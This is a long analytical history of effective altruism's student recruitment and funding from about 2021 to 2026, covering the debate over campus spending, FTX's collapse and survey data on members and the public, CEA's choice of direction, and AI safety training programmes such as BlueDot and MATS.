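A typical group started the year with a stall at the student fair, where members collected email addresses and perhaps gave away books. It invited everyone on the mailing list to an introductory talk, and those who liked the talk could join the introductory fellowship, a discussion course lasting several weeks. A handful of students met to argue about set readings with a facilitator, who might be only a year or two older. An organiser would also offer newcomers a walk or a coffee to talk about their plans. The most enthusiastic students went on a weekend retreat and then to a conference, where they met people who could tell them about internships, grants and jobs.

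Each step took more of the student's time and introduced them to people who were more involved. Gabriel Wu, for example, received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such risks, then went to a long workshop in California and a technical course the following winter. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group and went to work at OpenAI. Wu gave much of the credit to fellow students who kept reminding him to apply for things and made sure he "didn't get lost along the way".

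During the pandemic, groups moved their courses online, so students no longer needed a facilitator on their own campus, or even a local group. In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge ran an online seminar on AI safety with 168 participants and 28 facilitators from around the world. But online courses couldn't easily replace the dinners and chance conversations that had kept students like Wu involved.

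### Why elite universities

CEA reserved its most intensive support for 17 "focus universities", including Oxford, Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the London School of Economics. Claire Zabel, who made movement-building grants at Open Philanthropy, knew of nowhere else with so many extremely gifted people, and so many who would become very influential, at the age when people take on new values and career plans.

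Open Philanthropy also had data from a survey of 217 people it thought likely to have careers that were especially valuable for the long-term future. On average, they had first heard of EA or related ideas at college age. Four university groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact that the survey attributed to local groups of any kind.

This is weaker evidence for focusing on elite universities than it looks, because Open Philanthropy chose the respondents, and a funder looking for promising people may find them more easily at famous universities. The survey also cannot show what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. One commenter worried that the list had no universities in Australia, Canada, New Zealand or Singapore, where many excellent students speak fluent English.

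CEA's best argument for paying staff was the decline of the Stanford group. In 2015 it included several students who later became prominent in EA. Then people graduated and moved away, leaving only one active member for a few years. The group still ran some events, but nobody new became deeply engaged. Volunteer groups can easily collapse like this because their leaders leave every few years.

### Todd's comparison of money and people

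Funders were also becoming more willing to pay. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd published his comparison of EA's money and people on the 80,000 Hours site. He had thought the number of people might be catching up with the money between 2017 and 2019, but rising technology shares and the new wealth of FTX's founders changed his mind. He estimated that $46 billion was committed to EA, up from about $10 billion in 2015. He described this as growth of 37% a year, which is roughly right over five years, but over six years the rate would be 29%. He estimated that the number of committed members had grown by only 10–20% a year since 2018.

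Todd worried about a "funding overhang", meaning more money than the available people could put to good use. He illustrated it with figures he called "semi-made-up".

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income from the funds at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
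| Overhang | $125 million a year | $775 million a year |

The number of people triples in this example, but the overhang grows about sixfold. The calculation overstates how much money was spare, because it assumes that donors can spend money only on the work of people in the movement. A charity that distributes malaria nets can spend millions without hiring any effective altruists. Todd thought an overhang was less obvious in global health, and his argument was mainly about movement building and work on the long-term future.

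Todd also estimated the monetary value of these people's future work. If a year of someone's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 and the average career has 20 years left, each person's remaining work is worth $1–10 million. For 7,400 people, the total is $7.4 billion to $74 billion. Todd's central guess was about $20 billion, less than half the committed funds, though the top of his range is well above them.

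At a 2020 meeting of EA leaders, the median view was that donors should give away 3% of committed funds a year. Three percent of Todd's total would have been about $1.4 billion a year, more than three times what donors were giving. In *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* (July 2022), Ugarte updated some of Todd's figures but thought his total was roughly right.

If money is plentiful and people are scarce, it makes sense to spend money on finding people. Todd thought the worst shortages were specifically of people who could find good ways to spend large sums, run big projects and evaluate grants. Few 20-year-olds can do any of these things, so recruiting students would help only if they learned quickly or the money was still there when they were ready. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it.

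### Paying campus organisers

The number of focus universities with a funded organiser rose from six in 2020–21 to 13 the following year. Most of the organisers' jobs were small, since the 24 grants CEA had approved added up to only 7.4 full-time posts.

In autumn 2021 CEA announced a much larger programme, which would employ Campus Specialists on two-year contracts. A new graduate in the United States would start on $66,900 to $80,000, and specialists could spend 30% of their time on other projects. CEA hoped that by 2024 at least a dozen universities would have a "Campus Centre" with an office and full-time staff, and that each centre would help at least eight people a year start careers working on the world's most important problems. It told applicants they could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

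The job security was partly a response to problems with the earlier grants, which had lasted only a year at a time. Some organisers had been distressed that they might lose both their income and a meaningful career if they failed to meet standards they couldn't see. CEA apologised for this.

To show what a specialist might be worth, CEA imagined one who helped produce ten highly engaged graduates a year, each of whom would do an extra $2 million worth of good annually over a 40-year career. CEA discounted future work at 20% a year and arrived at about $80 million for the ten. It added that the real figure would be several times lower, because some of the graduates would have found EA anyway.

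The high discount rate of 20% makes this estimate depend heavily on what people do just after university. The first five years of a career account for 60% of its total value, so the graduates would have to do millions of dollars' worth of good in their twenties, though Todd thought people become much more productive up to their early thirties. Even if CEA's estimate were a hundred times too high, a specialist would still be worth $800,000 a year, ten times the top starting salary.

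Zabel said she generally advised strong community builders to keep recruiting, even if they could otherwise earn enough to give away more than $500,000 a year. CEA told applicants that running a group would help their careers, and named several former organisers who now worked across EA. A commenter pointed out that enthusiastic, hard-working people are more likely both to run a group and to get a good job later, so the examples didn't show that running a group had helped. CEA agreed that it should have been more careful.

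The programme lasted less than a year. In 2022 CEA explained that it had tried to support new university groups, established ones and city groups at the same time. Demand for basic services at the focus universities had more than tripled, and weekly online management calls had helped less than expected. In a CEA survey, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated the usefulness of its support at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for support from others. CEA warned that it had split its own services into finer categories, which may have lowered their scores.

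Funding continued, however. Open Philanthropy launched a fellowship to pay organisers at any university. It also launched the Century Fellowship, which offered particularly promising people starting their careers more than $100,000 a year for two years. CEA kept supporting new groups, and its *University Group Coordinator* job advertisement later put the number of university groups at over 150.

### The Future Fund and invited events

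FTX's founders gave much of their money through the Future Fund, which said it aimed to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. Even $300 million would have been about 30% of all EA giving that year. The fund also gave other people budgets to make grants on their own judgement, so that applicants with unusual ideas could ask more than one person for funding.

Supporters of this spending thought recruitment had already paid for itself many times over. By one estimate in 2022, EA had raised more than $30 billion after spending about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. But nearly all of that money was still unspent, and FTX's share vanished when the company went bankrupt that November. The average return is also weak evidence of what another free dinner or conference ticket would achieve.

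Students noticed the increase in spending. A few years earlier, people at EA meetings had bonded over their discomfort at spending money in expensive restaurants. Now some groups paid for weekly restaurant dinners and took members on retreats with all expenses covered. Conference-goers could get their flights paid for, and FTX funded a programme for visitors to the Bahamas, where it was based.

Organisers also ran more events for selected participants. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, hosted a winter retreat called Icecone that several university organisers attended. In CEA's survey, organisers of newer groups seemed to get more from longer events such as Icecone than from CEA's short retreats. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) advertised three weeks of all-expenses-paid training in machine learning for about 20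 "technically talented effective altruists". The Atlas Fellowship offered scholarships and a summer programme to secondary-school students, so it would take years to find out what they did with their careers.

Inviting people to a workshop lets organisers choose those with the most ability and interest and give them more time with experts, but it also increases the pressure to agree. One student later recalled going home from an EA retreat convinced that AI safety was the most important cause, after hearing almost everyone there say so. The student took several months to "sober up" and realise that people had been friendlier to someone who held that view. Other retreats put more emphasis on thinking things through. *We ran an AI timelines retreat* describes a weekend for 12 students from four American universities, who studied current AI systems to form their own views on how the technology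 would develop.

After years of caution, EA's leaders also sought public attention again. In 2022, MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* to persuade a wide audience of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The *New Yorker* published a positive profile of him that August (EA Forum).

### Criticism of the spending

In 2022 one critic within the movement reported answering objections to its spending more often than the usual objections to its ideas. People asked whether a transatlantic flight to a conference was a good use of charitable money, and whether effective altruists seriously believed the best way to help the world was to send privileged students to a rented house for the weekend. Committed members raised these objections too. A good charity could save a life for roughly $5,000, so the money spent on an expensive retreat could have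 saved lives instead. Newcomers were also confused to hear that EA had more money than it could spend well while people were still dying of malaria.

Another worry was that the money would make it harder to think clearly. A first-year student newly interested in EA who learns that running a longtermist group brings a salary and free trips abroad would have a strong reason to stop looking for flaws in longtermism. The same critic had met several organisers who weren't convinced by longtermism but went along with it for the money, and had heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, whether it was worth pretending to be an effective altruist for a free trip. Grant recipients might also hesitate to criticise their funders.

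Other critics worried less that sincere people would fool themselves than that the money would attract insincere people. Frugality had once been a useful test of sincerity, because few people will live cheaply and give away their income merely to look good, but flying to a conference at someone else's expense showed nothing about it.

Defenders replied that frugality also had drawbacks. A group that refuses to pay for a bigger table at the student fair may lose sign-ups worth more than the money it saves. People with children, or from poor families, may be unable to work for very little. One person who hired for EA roles said candidates asked why the pay was so high less often than they asked why such important work didn't pay more. Early members had mostly been people who didn't mind living cheaply, so their discomfort with the spending was a poor guide to what outsiders would think.

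Defenders also pointed out that the Future Fund had rejected more than 95% of the applications in its first open call. That is evidence that money wasn't available to everyone who asked, but it doesn't show that the fund could tell sincere applicants from those who only seemed sincere. Some defenders accepted part of the criticism and recommended avoiding luxury, especially on campuses, and never joking about how much money there was to spend.

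Nobody had good data on whether the spending attracted more useful people than it repelled. A survey of guests at a free retreat can't reach the students who stayed away because it was free. *EA culture is special we should proceed with intentionality* argued more broadly that decisions about money were shaping EA's culture for years to come, whether anyone intended it or not. It called for leaders to be more open about how they made those decisions.

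### Criticism of campus methods

The person who attacked campus recruiting in the most detail, in 2022, had read about EA for years before university but was still put off by the local group. The group advertised walks with a committee member who would give career advice. It seemed to the critic to be trying too hard, and reminded them of student religious societies. Other students said EA was a trick to get people to sign away their future income.

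Some organisers read their introductory talks from a script. Some also kept notes on individual students, without asking them first, in the kind of software sales teams use to track customers. The critic found this repellent and was surprised that many organisers saw nothing odd about it. A friend of the critic had joined an introductory fellowship and, at the organisers' invitation, raised objections in the first session. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and spent the following sessions building on the claims he had disputed.

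The critic blamed the goal of producing "highly engaged" members. Two hypothetical newcomers illustrate the problem. Alice has heard many persuasive people argue for strange ideas, so she suspends judgement and looks for holes in the argument. Bob feels aimless and would like somebody to tell him what to do. An organiser who has to show results by the summer will spend more time with Bob, although Alice may be better at working out which problems matter most. EA leaders had recently named this ability to set priorities as one of the skills they most needed. If Bob becomes an organiser and recruits people like himself, the movement will gradually lose its sceptics.

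James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, which supported university groups, agreed with much of this but explained it differently. He said most student organisers had a few hours a week and a degree to finish, so they talked to people who already agreed because it was easier. He had seen little sign that they were trying hard to meet CEA's target, which he considered rather vague, and he thought most groups were too chaotic to pursue any target efficiently. He thought more money and staff would give organisers time for Alice.

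Both explanations may be partly right. Paying organisers should help if they neglect Alice because they are tired, but it could make things worse if they neglect her because funders count committed members, since pay would give them more reason to care about the count. CEA's plans for the Campus Centres did include a yearly number of recruits. Todd had also said, in *What does the growth of EA mean for our priorities*, that if he had to judge EA's growth by one thing, it would be how fast the number of highly engaged people was growing.

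James advised organisers to make sure people had a chance to hear about EA, and to accept that some would disagree. "A patient EA carefully explains ideas, a hurried EA aims to persuade," he wrote. He also wanted more groups devoted to a single cause, such as animal welfare or AI, so that people could take part without committing to EA as a whole.

The critic relied mainly on personal experience and stories from a few friends, which can't show how common these problems were. Organisers knew which students came back each week but rarely asked the others why they had left. Even if asked, someone who thought the group was like a cult might not have answered honestly.

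## The collapse of FTX and the retreat from growth, 2022–2024

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. He was much closer to effective altruism than an ordinary donor. MacAskill had suggested earning to give to Bankman-Fried when the latter was a student at MIT. Bankman-Fried went into finance, founded a trading firm and then FTX, and became the most famous person to have followed that advice. People from EA organisations ran his Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it. A writer who posts as hbesceli, and who managed CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, recalls in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) that many of the movement's leaders had "supported, celebrated and elevated" Bankman-Fried.

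FTX's collapse first affected funding, because the FTX founders' foundation closed. West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, called the closure by far the biggest effect on fundraising. A couple of the remaining large donors became warier of funding movement building, a few others gave more to fill the gap, and most carried on as before. West guessed that the collapse had hardly hurt fundraising for particular causes and had mildly to moderately hurt fundraising for community building. He relied on anecdotes from fundraisers at organisations linked to Effective Ventures, the charity that CEA legally belonged to.

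The collapse also undid much of the case for spending heavily on recruitment, which had rested on the belief that EA had more money than people to use it. The Centre for Effective Altruism later admitted that many organisations, itself included, had never learned to raise money because they could always ask Open Philanthropy or FTX. The movement now needed small donors again, after they had come to feel unimportant.

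### What members thought

Rethink Priorities was already running the 2022 EA Survey when FTX collapsed. In December it added questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. Their memories may have exaggerated the drop, but people who took the main survey after the news also gave lower ratings than those who took it before, at every level of engagement.

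A half-point drop is larger than it sounds because most ratings lie within a narrow range. As one reader of West's post pointed out, someone who rates the community 3 out of 10 has probably left. Jamie Elsey, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, replied that of the 951 people who had given both ratings, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and 4% had become more satisfied.

Of the respondents, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that build and fund the movement, and 48% had concerns about those organisations' leaders. Only 25% had concerns about EA's principles. Some 31% had substantially lost trust in EA leaders or public figures other than FTX staff. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, though they trusted CEA least.

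Rethink Priorities ran a smaller survey a year later, and its 398 respondents were even less satisfied (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*).

| When | Who answered | Average satisfaction, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | EA Survey | 7.26 |
| 2022 | EA Survey, before and after the collapse | 7.16 |
| Late 2022 | Those who answered after 7 November | 6.99 |
| December 2023 – January 2024 | Follow-up survey | 6.77 |
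| 2024 | EA Survey | 7.11 |

Respondents to the follow-up survey believed they had become more satisfied since the collapse, but they may have misremembered. Those whom the researchers could match to their earlier answers recalled a rating of 6.9 from late 2022, when they had actually given 7.4. Moss and colleagues thought it more likely that people were remembering a low point some months later, when more details of the scandal had come out.

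The apparent recovery in the 2024 average may partly reflect who answered the survey. People who joined in 2024 gave an average rating of 7.55, while those who joined before 2010 gave 6.25. If unhappy long-standing members leave and happier new ones arrive, the average can hold steady without anyone becoming happier. The follow-up survey also recruited through fewer channels than the full EA Survey, so some of the dip before 2024 may be due to the sample.

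Members' actions matter more for recruitment than their feelings. In December 2022, 38% of respondents said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. A year later, 31% had stopped using the name while still promoting EA projects or ideas, and another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA at all. Over the year, 39% had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. These figures probably understate the retreat, because people who had left EA altogether were unlikely to fill in a survey about it.

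### Misconduct reports and OpenAI's board

EA received more bad publicity in 2023. Early that year, the press reported women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in EA circles. In November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. News coverage linked some of the board members to EA.

FTX seems to have bothered members more than the OpenAI affair or the harassment scandals did. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community in the follow-up survey, 13% said FTX was a very important reason, 4% said the same of the OpenAI affair and 3% of scandals involving harassment. The survey opened less than a month after Altman's dismissal, so the OpenAI figure may be higher than it would have been later. More people gave reasons unrelated to any particular scandal, such as the movement's leadership (20%) or how it chose its causes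 (22%).

The 3% figure for harassment probably understates the wider problem. Complaints about diversity and inclusion, including sexism, appeared in 38% of the answers when less important reasons were included. Men were also more satisfied than other respondents in 2024 (7.24 versus 6.88). That gap was almost the same in the previous EA Survey, so there is no sign that the reports widened it. But these surveys don't include women who read the reports and decided never to attend a meeting.

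### What the public thought

Most of the public had not heard of EA, so they had no opinion of it for FTX's collapse to change. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* found that about 3% of Americans had plausibly heard of it in 2023, or about 1% on a stricter test. Polls between May 2022 and October 2023 showed no dramatic rise in awareness, even though FTX was in the news for much of that time.

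In 2024 Rethink Priorities began Pulse, a larger series of polls, with a survey of 4,890 US adults. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) covers the second round, which reached about 5,600 between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain what EA was, only 1–2% showed any real knowledge of it, about the same as in 2024.

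Of the people who knew about EA, 65–70% felt positively about it and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated EA about a point lower than those who hadn't. FTX may have put them off, but some may have heard of EA only because of FTX. In the 2024 round, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what EA was, and all nine disliked EA. These comparisons also rest on a small sample, since only 1–2% of the 5,600 respondents, or about 55 to 110 people, knew about EA.

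The researchers read a short description of EA to everyone who hadn't heard of it. It mentioned evidence, cost-effective charities, factory farming and AI, but not FTX. About 57% liked the idea and 7% disliked it. Support was slightly lower than in 2024, particularly among Republicans, but FTX is an unlikely cause because the share of people who had heard of it had fallen from 19% to 16%.

### Why members reacted more strongly

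The simplest explanation is that few outsiders could connect FTX with EA, because few had heard of EA. Members knew about both, and many had relied on the judgement of leaders who had praised Bankman-Fried. Some had also relied on his money. The most engaged members were more worried than others about EA's organisations and leaders, but less worried about its principles.

The two groups also answered different questions. Members rated a community they belonged to and organisations they dealt with, while most of the public rated a paragraph about doing good. Members' views of EA's ideas were much closer to the public's, and two-thirds said the crisis had given them no concerns about EA's principles.

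West concluded that FTX had not changed overall attitudes towards EA much. But a national average is weak evidence of what the people EA usually recruits think. Vaidehi Agarwalla suggested in reply that machine-learning researchers, academics and technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area might think much worse of EA than its members or the general public did, because they were close enough to have followed the news. West had also heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed. He knew of no plans to survey these groups.

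A survey on university campuses between November 2022 and February 2023 found 233 students who had come across EA, and only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. But the students were asked what EA meant and where they had first heard of it. A commenter, Jason, objected that a student could think less of EA because of FTX without mentioning it in either answer. Asking directly about concerns would have been a better test.

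In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the collapse of FTX lowered the inclination of people already aware of EA and had little effect on anyone else. That left plenty of people to recruit, but the greater danger was that members would stop recruiting them. The surveys give some evidence that many members did stop.

### The fall in participation

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) used publicly available data on EA activity and found a broad decline, though 80,000 Hours was largely unaffected. By October 2023, donations through EA Funds were back to 2020 levels. The introductory page on EA's main website had fewer views than ever, and the newsletter was losing subscribers after years of steady growth. The EA Forum had stopped growing, even though that year's sharp rise in public interest in AI might have been expected to bring in readers.

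The timing fits FTX's collapse better than other possible causes, such as high inflation or falling cryptocurrency prices, which had made some donors poorer. Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value in the year before FTX failed, while the EA figures began to fall just afterwards. For the newsletter, a simpler explanation may be that organisations were promoting it less.

The causes are even harder to separate in 2024, because CEA chose not to pursue growth that year. Its spending had risen from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff had grown only from 24 to 34. In 2024 it cut spending by $5.9 million, mostly from events, and hired more than 20 people. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) later described the falls in engagement with its programmes during 2023 and 2024 as "moderate", without giving a figure. Some of the fall must have come from FTX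 and some from CEA's own decisions, but a single total doesn't show how much came from each. The slowdown after 2015 had been hard to explain for the same reason.

CEA had expected a larger fall from the combination of a scandal and a budget cut, so it found the result encouraging. Its unfinished estimates also suggested that the community was still larger in 2025 than in 2021. Matt Reardon, a former careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, blamed EA's decline mostly on its own members, who he said had accepted their critics' account out of shame and refused to argue back. In his view, growth stopped because the people who should have been recruiting were embarrassed to do it. The survey answers about avoiding the name fit his explanation, but they would look much the same if members had decided that some of the criticism was right.

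### Choosing a direction for CEA

CEA also had no permanent head. In April 2023 it announced that Ben West would lead it until it found one (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director*, 2023). Later that month, *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director* (Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel, 2023) asked the community for names and said the search committee was "both open to and enthusiastic about" candidates who wanted to change CEA significantly. In response, *CEA should invest in helping altruists navigate advanced AI* proposed that CEA help people work out how to do good while AI was advancing quickly, whether through AI safety or something else.

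CEA's search committee received over 400 nominations for CEO, according to *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO* (Dalton, 2023). More than 25 people applied, and about 20 of them drafted a strategy for CEA. The committee said it cared more about how well candidates reasoned than whether it agreed with their plans.

*Grumpy Squid's quick takes* doubted that the choice would make much difference, because trustees and funders would limit whoever got the job. Open Philanthropy had given CEA an estimated $30 million in under a year, and Zabel, who led its grantmaking for the EA community, was one of the three people running the search. In December 2023, the job went to Zach Robinson, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy.

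In August 2024, *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) ruled out turning CEA into an organisation for AI safety or any other single cause. CEA would promote four principles: helping more people is better than helping fewer, the truth matters more than defending your own ideas, help should go to those who need it most, however distant or unlike you they are, and limited money and time force you to choose.

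Robinson argued that some people, himself included, will respond to these principles when they wouldn't respond to a cause. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety, but Robinson regarded it as a delusion of privileged technology workers. He joined Open Philanthropy to do as much good as he could, and changed his mind about AI after many hours talking to people who shared his principles, often vegans who gave away a tenth of their income. He also thought that a community built on principles could move to new problems as they appeared. Carey had doubted that members would do this, but Robinson said that hundreds had changed the focus of their work.

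The collapse of FTX was one of the better arguments for recruiting people to single causes instead of to EA as a whole. When people who work on malaria, hens and AI share a name, a scandal in one part of the movement can hurt the rest. West's impression was that donors had kept supporting particular causes but become more hesitant about community building, which suggests that most of the damage was to the shared name. Robinson acknowledged the risk of a scandal spreading. He also accepted that a narrower organisation could build more expertise and better contacts in its field, and that EA had problems with diversity, conflicts of interest and echo chambers. He thought these were reasons to improve the community, and that other organisations could recruit for single causes.

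It is unclear how neutral CEA could be between causes. About a third of the main-stage content at its 2023 conferences covered no particular cause. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development and 15% about animal welfare. Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks team provided most of CEA's money, and Robinson said it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. He expected AI safety to keep receiving the most attention, though he wanted more varied funding. One commenter on his post complained that CEA's principles were vague and that it had stated the same ones for years, so there was little reason to expect it to do better.

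A principles-first approach can work even if organisers prefer AI safety, as long as newcomers can argue for other causes and be taken seriously. It fails if the discussion of principles only leads newcomers to a conclusion the organisers have already reached. Recruiting for AI safety directly would then be more honest and probably cheaper.

### Reputation or trust

CEA described much of the damage from FTX as damage to EA's "brand". It thought the movement had let critics define it by failing to explain itself, and it planned to hire communications staff and make its case to a wider audience. This plan is reasonable given the public surveys. Most people know nothing about EA and like the idea when they hear it, so EA can still influence their first impression.

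hbesceli replied that FTX had happened within EA as well as to it. Members can't check every claim for themselves and have to rely on leaders, so it matters whether those leaders deserve to be relied on. Some of the trust that people lost, in this view, they were right to lose. Better communications wouldn't fix that. EA would need to look at its governance, its openness and the way it holds people to account.

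Any judgment of the movement's leaders depends heavily on what they could reasonably have known. Todd's warning about FTX concerned its market value, and Reardon says nobody suspected fraud. Shelby McIntyre, a former CEA employee, thought the movement should at some point accept that there had been one bad actor and get back to work. But even if leaders were not at fault for missing the fraud, they may still have been unwise to make one donor so prominent.

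They can also handle the aftermath badly. In June 2023 Michael Plant commented on West's post that his own trust had suffered partly because leaders went quiet, citing legal reasons he found implausible. He also could think of no major reform proposed since. CEA did later publish lessons from Effective Ventures, which hbesceli thought valuable, and began to separate from that charity. Another commenter didn't want the old trust back because they thought it had bordered on hero worship.

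The member surveys fit hbesceli's account better than CEA's. Members' trust in both CEA and Open Philanthropy fell slightly further during 2023. If the trouble were mainly bad press, trust should have started to return as the headlines faded. By the end of 2023, 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, while 26% disagreed, and 41% thought EA had a vacuum of leadership.

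## Training programmes that bring people into AI safety, 2021–2026

While CEA was deciding whether to keep recruiting for effective altruism (EA) as a whole, AI safety was becoming much easier to enter without going through the movement. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the older route through EA. At 14 he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which led him to LessWrong and EA. At Cambridge he made friends in the EA group, but AI safety seemed vague to him and he expected to work in finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try the field before deciding whether to commit his career to it. After three internships, he took a job at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

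Nanda tells this story in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving for recruitment and training, thinks that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now more often come to the field directly.

Recruiting people directly into AI safety is quicker than recruiting them through effective altruism. A programmer who already worries about AI can start with a course on AI, without first spending weeks on malaria nets and moral philosophy. Direct recruitment also reaches specialists who would never join a movement. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) arranges open problems by branch of mathematics so that mathematicians can find the ones in their own field. MATS, a programme of mentored research, has advertised on an academic mailing list for linguists.

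The main argument for recruiting through EA is that the field needs people who keep asking whether their work does any good. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, told Bergal that getting people who already cared about the scale of a problem to think hard about AI had gone well in the past. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, saw some worrying signs that people in AI safety were losing sight of the wider aim, though she had also met some who questioned the prevailing view of what to work on. Direct recruitment should work well if the field mostly needs engineers for agreed projects, but a few weeks of moral philosophy may be worth the delay if it needs people to choose the projects.

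### 80,000 Hours chooses AI

80,000 Hours had long been one of the main ways into EA. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In the announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), Bowerman wrote that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were large and that few people were working on them.

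The version on the organisation's own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), said "within the next decade" instead. The difference matters a lot for careers advice, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2025 might finish just as AGI arrives on the first timetable, but would have several years to work before it arrives on the second.

80,000 Hours kept its older articles online but expected roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content to be about AGI. A self-described newcomer to EA wrote in *80,000 Hours pivots to AI* that the change might be justified but the lack of consultation was worrying. Another reader asked why 80,000 Hours hadn't set up a separate brand for AI careers, and what would happen to people who usually discover EA through global health. Jess Binksmith replied for 80,000 Hours that its career guide would still help people whatever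 cause they chose, and that an explicit focus made its views clearer.

Her second point is good, because an adviser who thinks AI is the most pressing problem but presents causes neutrally is misleading readers a little. But candour doesn't help someone who wants detailed, up-to-date advice about a career in global health, and 80,000 Hours now planned to write much less of it.

### Courses and campus groups

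The usual first step is a course. BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety, similar to the seminar EA Cambridge ran in 2021, and helps its students look for work. It has reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven, according to 80,000 Hours. This is possible because volunteers lead the discussions, so a course can take more students whenever it finds more volunteers. Nearly 1,000 former students, about one in seven, now work full-time in AI safety, though some were probably heading there already.

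Campus groups offer much the same reading and more social contact. Adam Kaufman had thought since childhood that a superintelligent machine would be frightening, but he assumed nobody would build one in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the AI Safety Student Team and made most of his close friends there. On one of its retreats he talked to Shlegeris in a hot tub, a conversation he thinks was probably necessary for getting his current job. He applied to MATS, worked with mentors from Redwood and has been at Redwood ever since. Kaufman had already worried about AI for years, but he credits the group with making him seriously consider working on the problem himself.

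Such groups can collapse quickly when a good organiser graduates, as the Stanford EA group nearly did. Kairos, which supports campus groups, tries to prevent this by training and mentoring organisers through the Pathfinder Fellowship. It also gives groups money and advice. So far most Pathfinder fellows have gone on to look for research jobs, including many who had the experience to run programmes.

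Two further programmes prepare people for research itself. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills needed to run experiments on AI systems. SPAR, also run by Kairos, pairs people with a mentor for a remote research project, so they can find out whether they like research without moving to California or London.

### How MATS chooses and trains researchers

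MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. By April 2024 it had run five programmes for 213 people, according to its talk at the TAIS 2024 conference. By the time MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, the total had reached 446 people.

Each fellow spends 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, who might work at a university, a non-profit, the UK's AI Security Institute or an AI company. Fellows get a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, along with housing, meals and travel. A research manager helps them keep the project moving. The stipends and computing budgets alone would cost $3.24 million for 120 fellows.

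About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. A language model first removed people who clearly fell short of the minimum standard. It then scored the rest against written criteria, and about 600 went through to the mentors, who ranked the people applying to work with them. For experimental research the score was:

*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

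MATS based 50% of the technical mark on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It also adjusted the research mark for relevance, counting it in full if the applicant's experience matched their chosen projects, but multiplying it by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

That adjustment gives an applicant from AI safety with perfect marks for research 0.50 points, while an applicant from a distant field with the same marks gets 0.30. Mathematics is worth at most 0.07 points, so it can't make up the difference. MATS may be right to prefer people who can start immediately, since the programme lasts only 12 weeks. But advertising to linguists will bring in few linguists if the scoring then favours people who already do similar work.

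MATS says 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. One of these founders is Marius Hobbhahn, who paused his doctorate and took part in early 2023. He used the time to develop a research agenda and find colleagues, then started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

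However, some people counted as "working in AI safety" are in insecure positions. *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* followed a group who had stayed on after the main programme to continue their research. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation. A third were doing independent research, 22% were doing a doctorate and 17% had not found work. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but the organisers found no clear case of any of them succeeding. Those results are from December 2024, and later groups may have done better.

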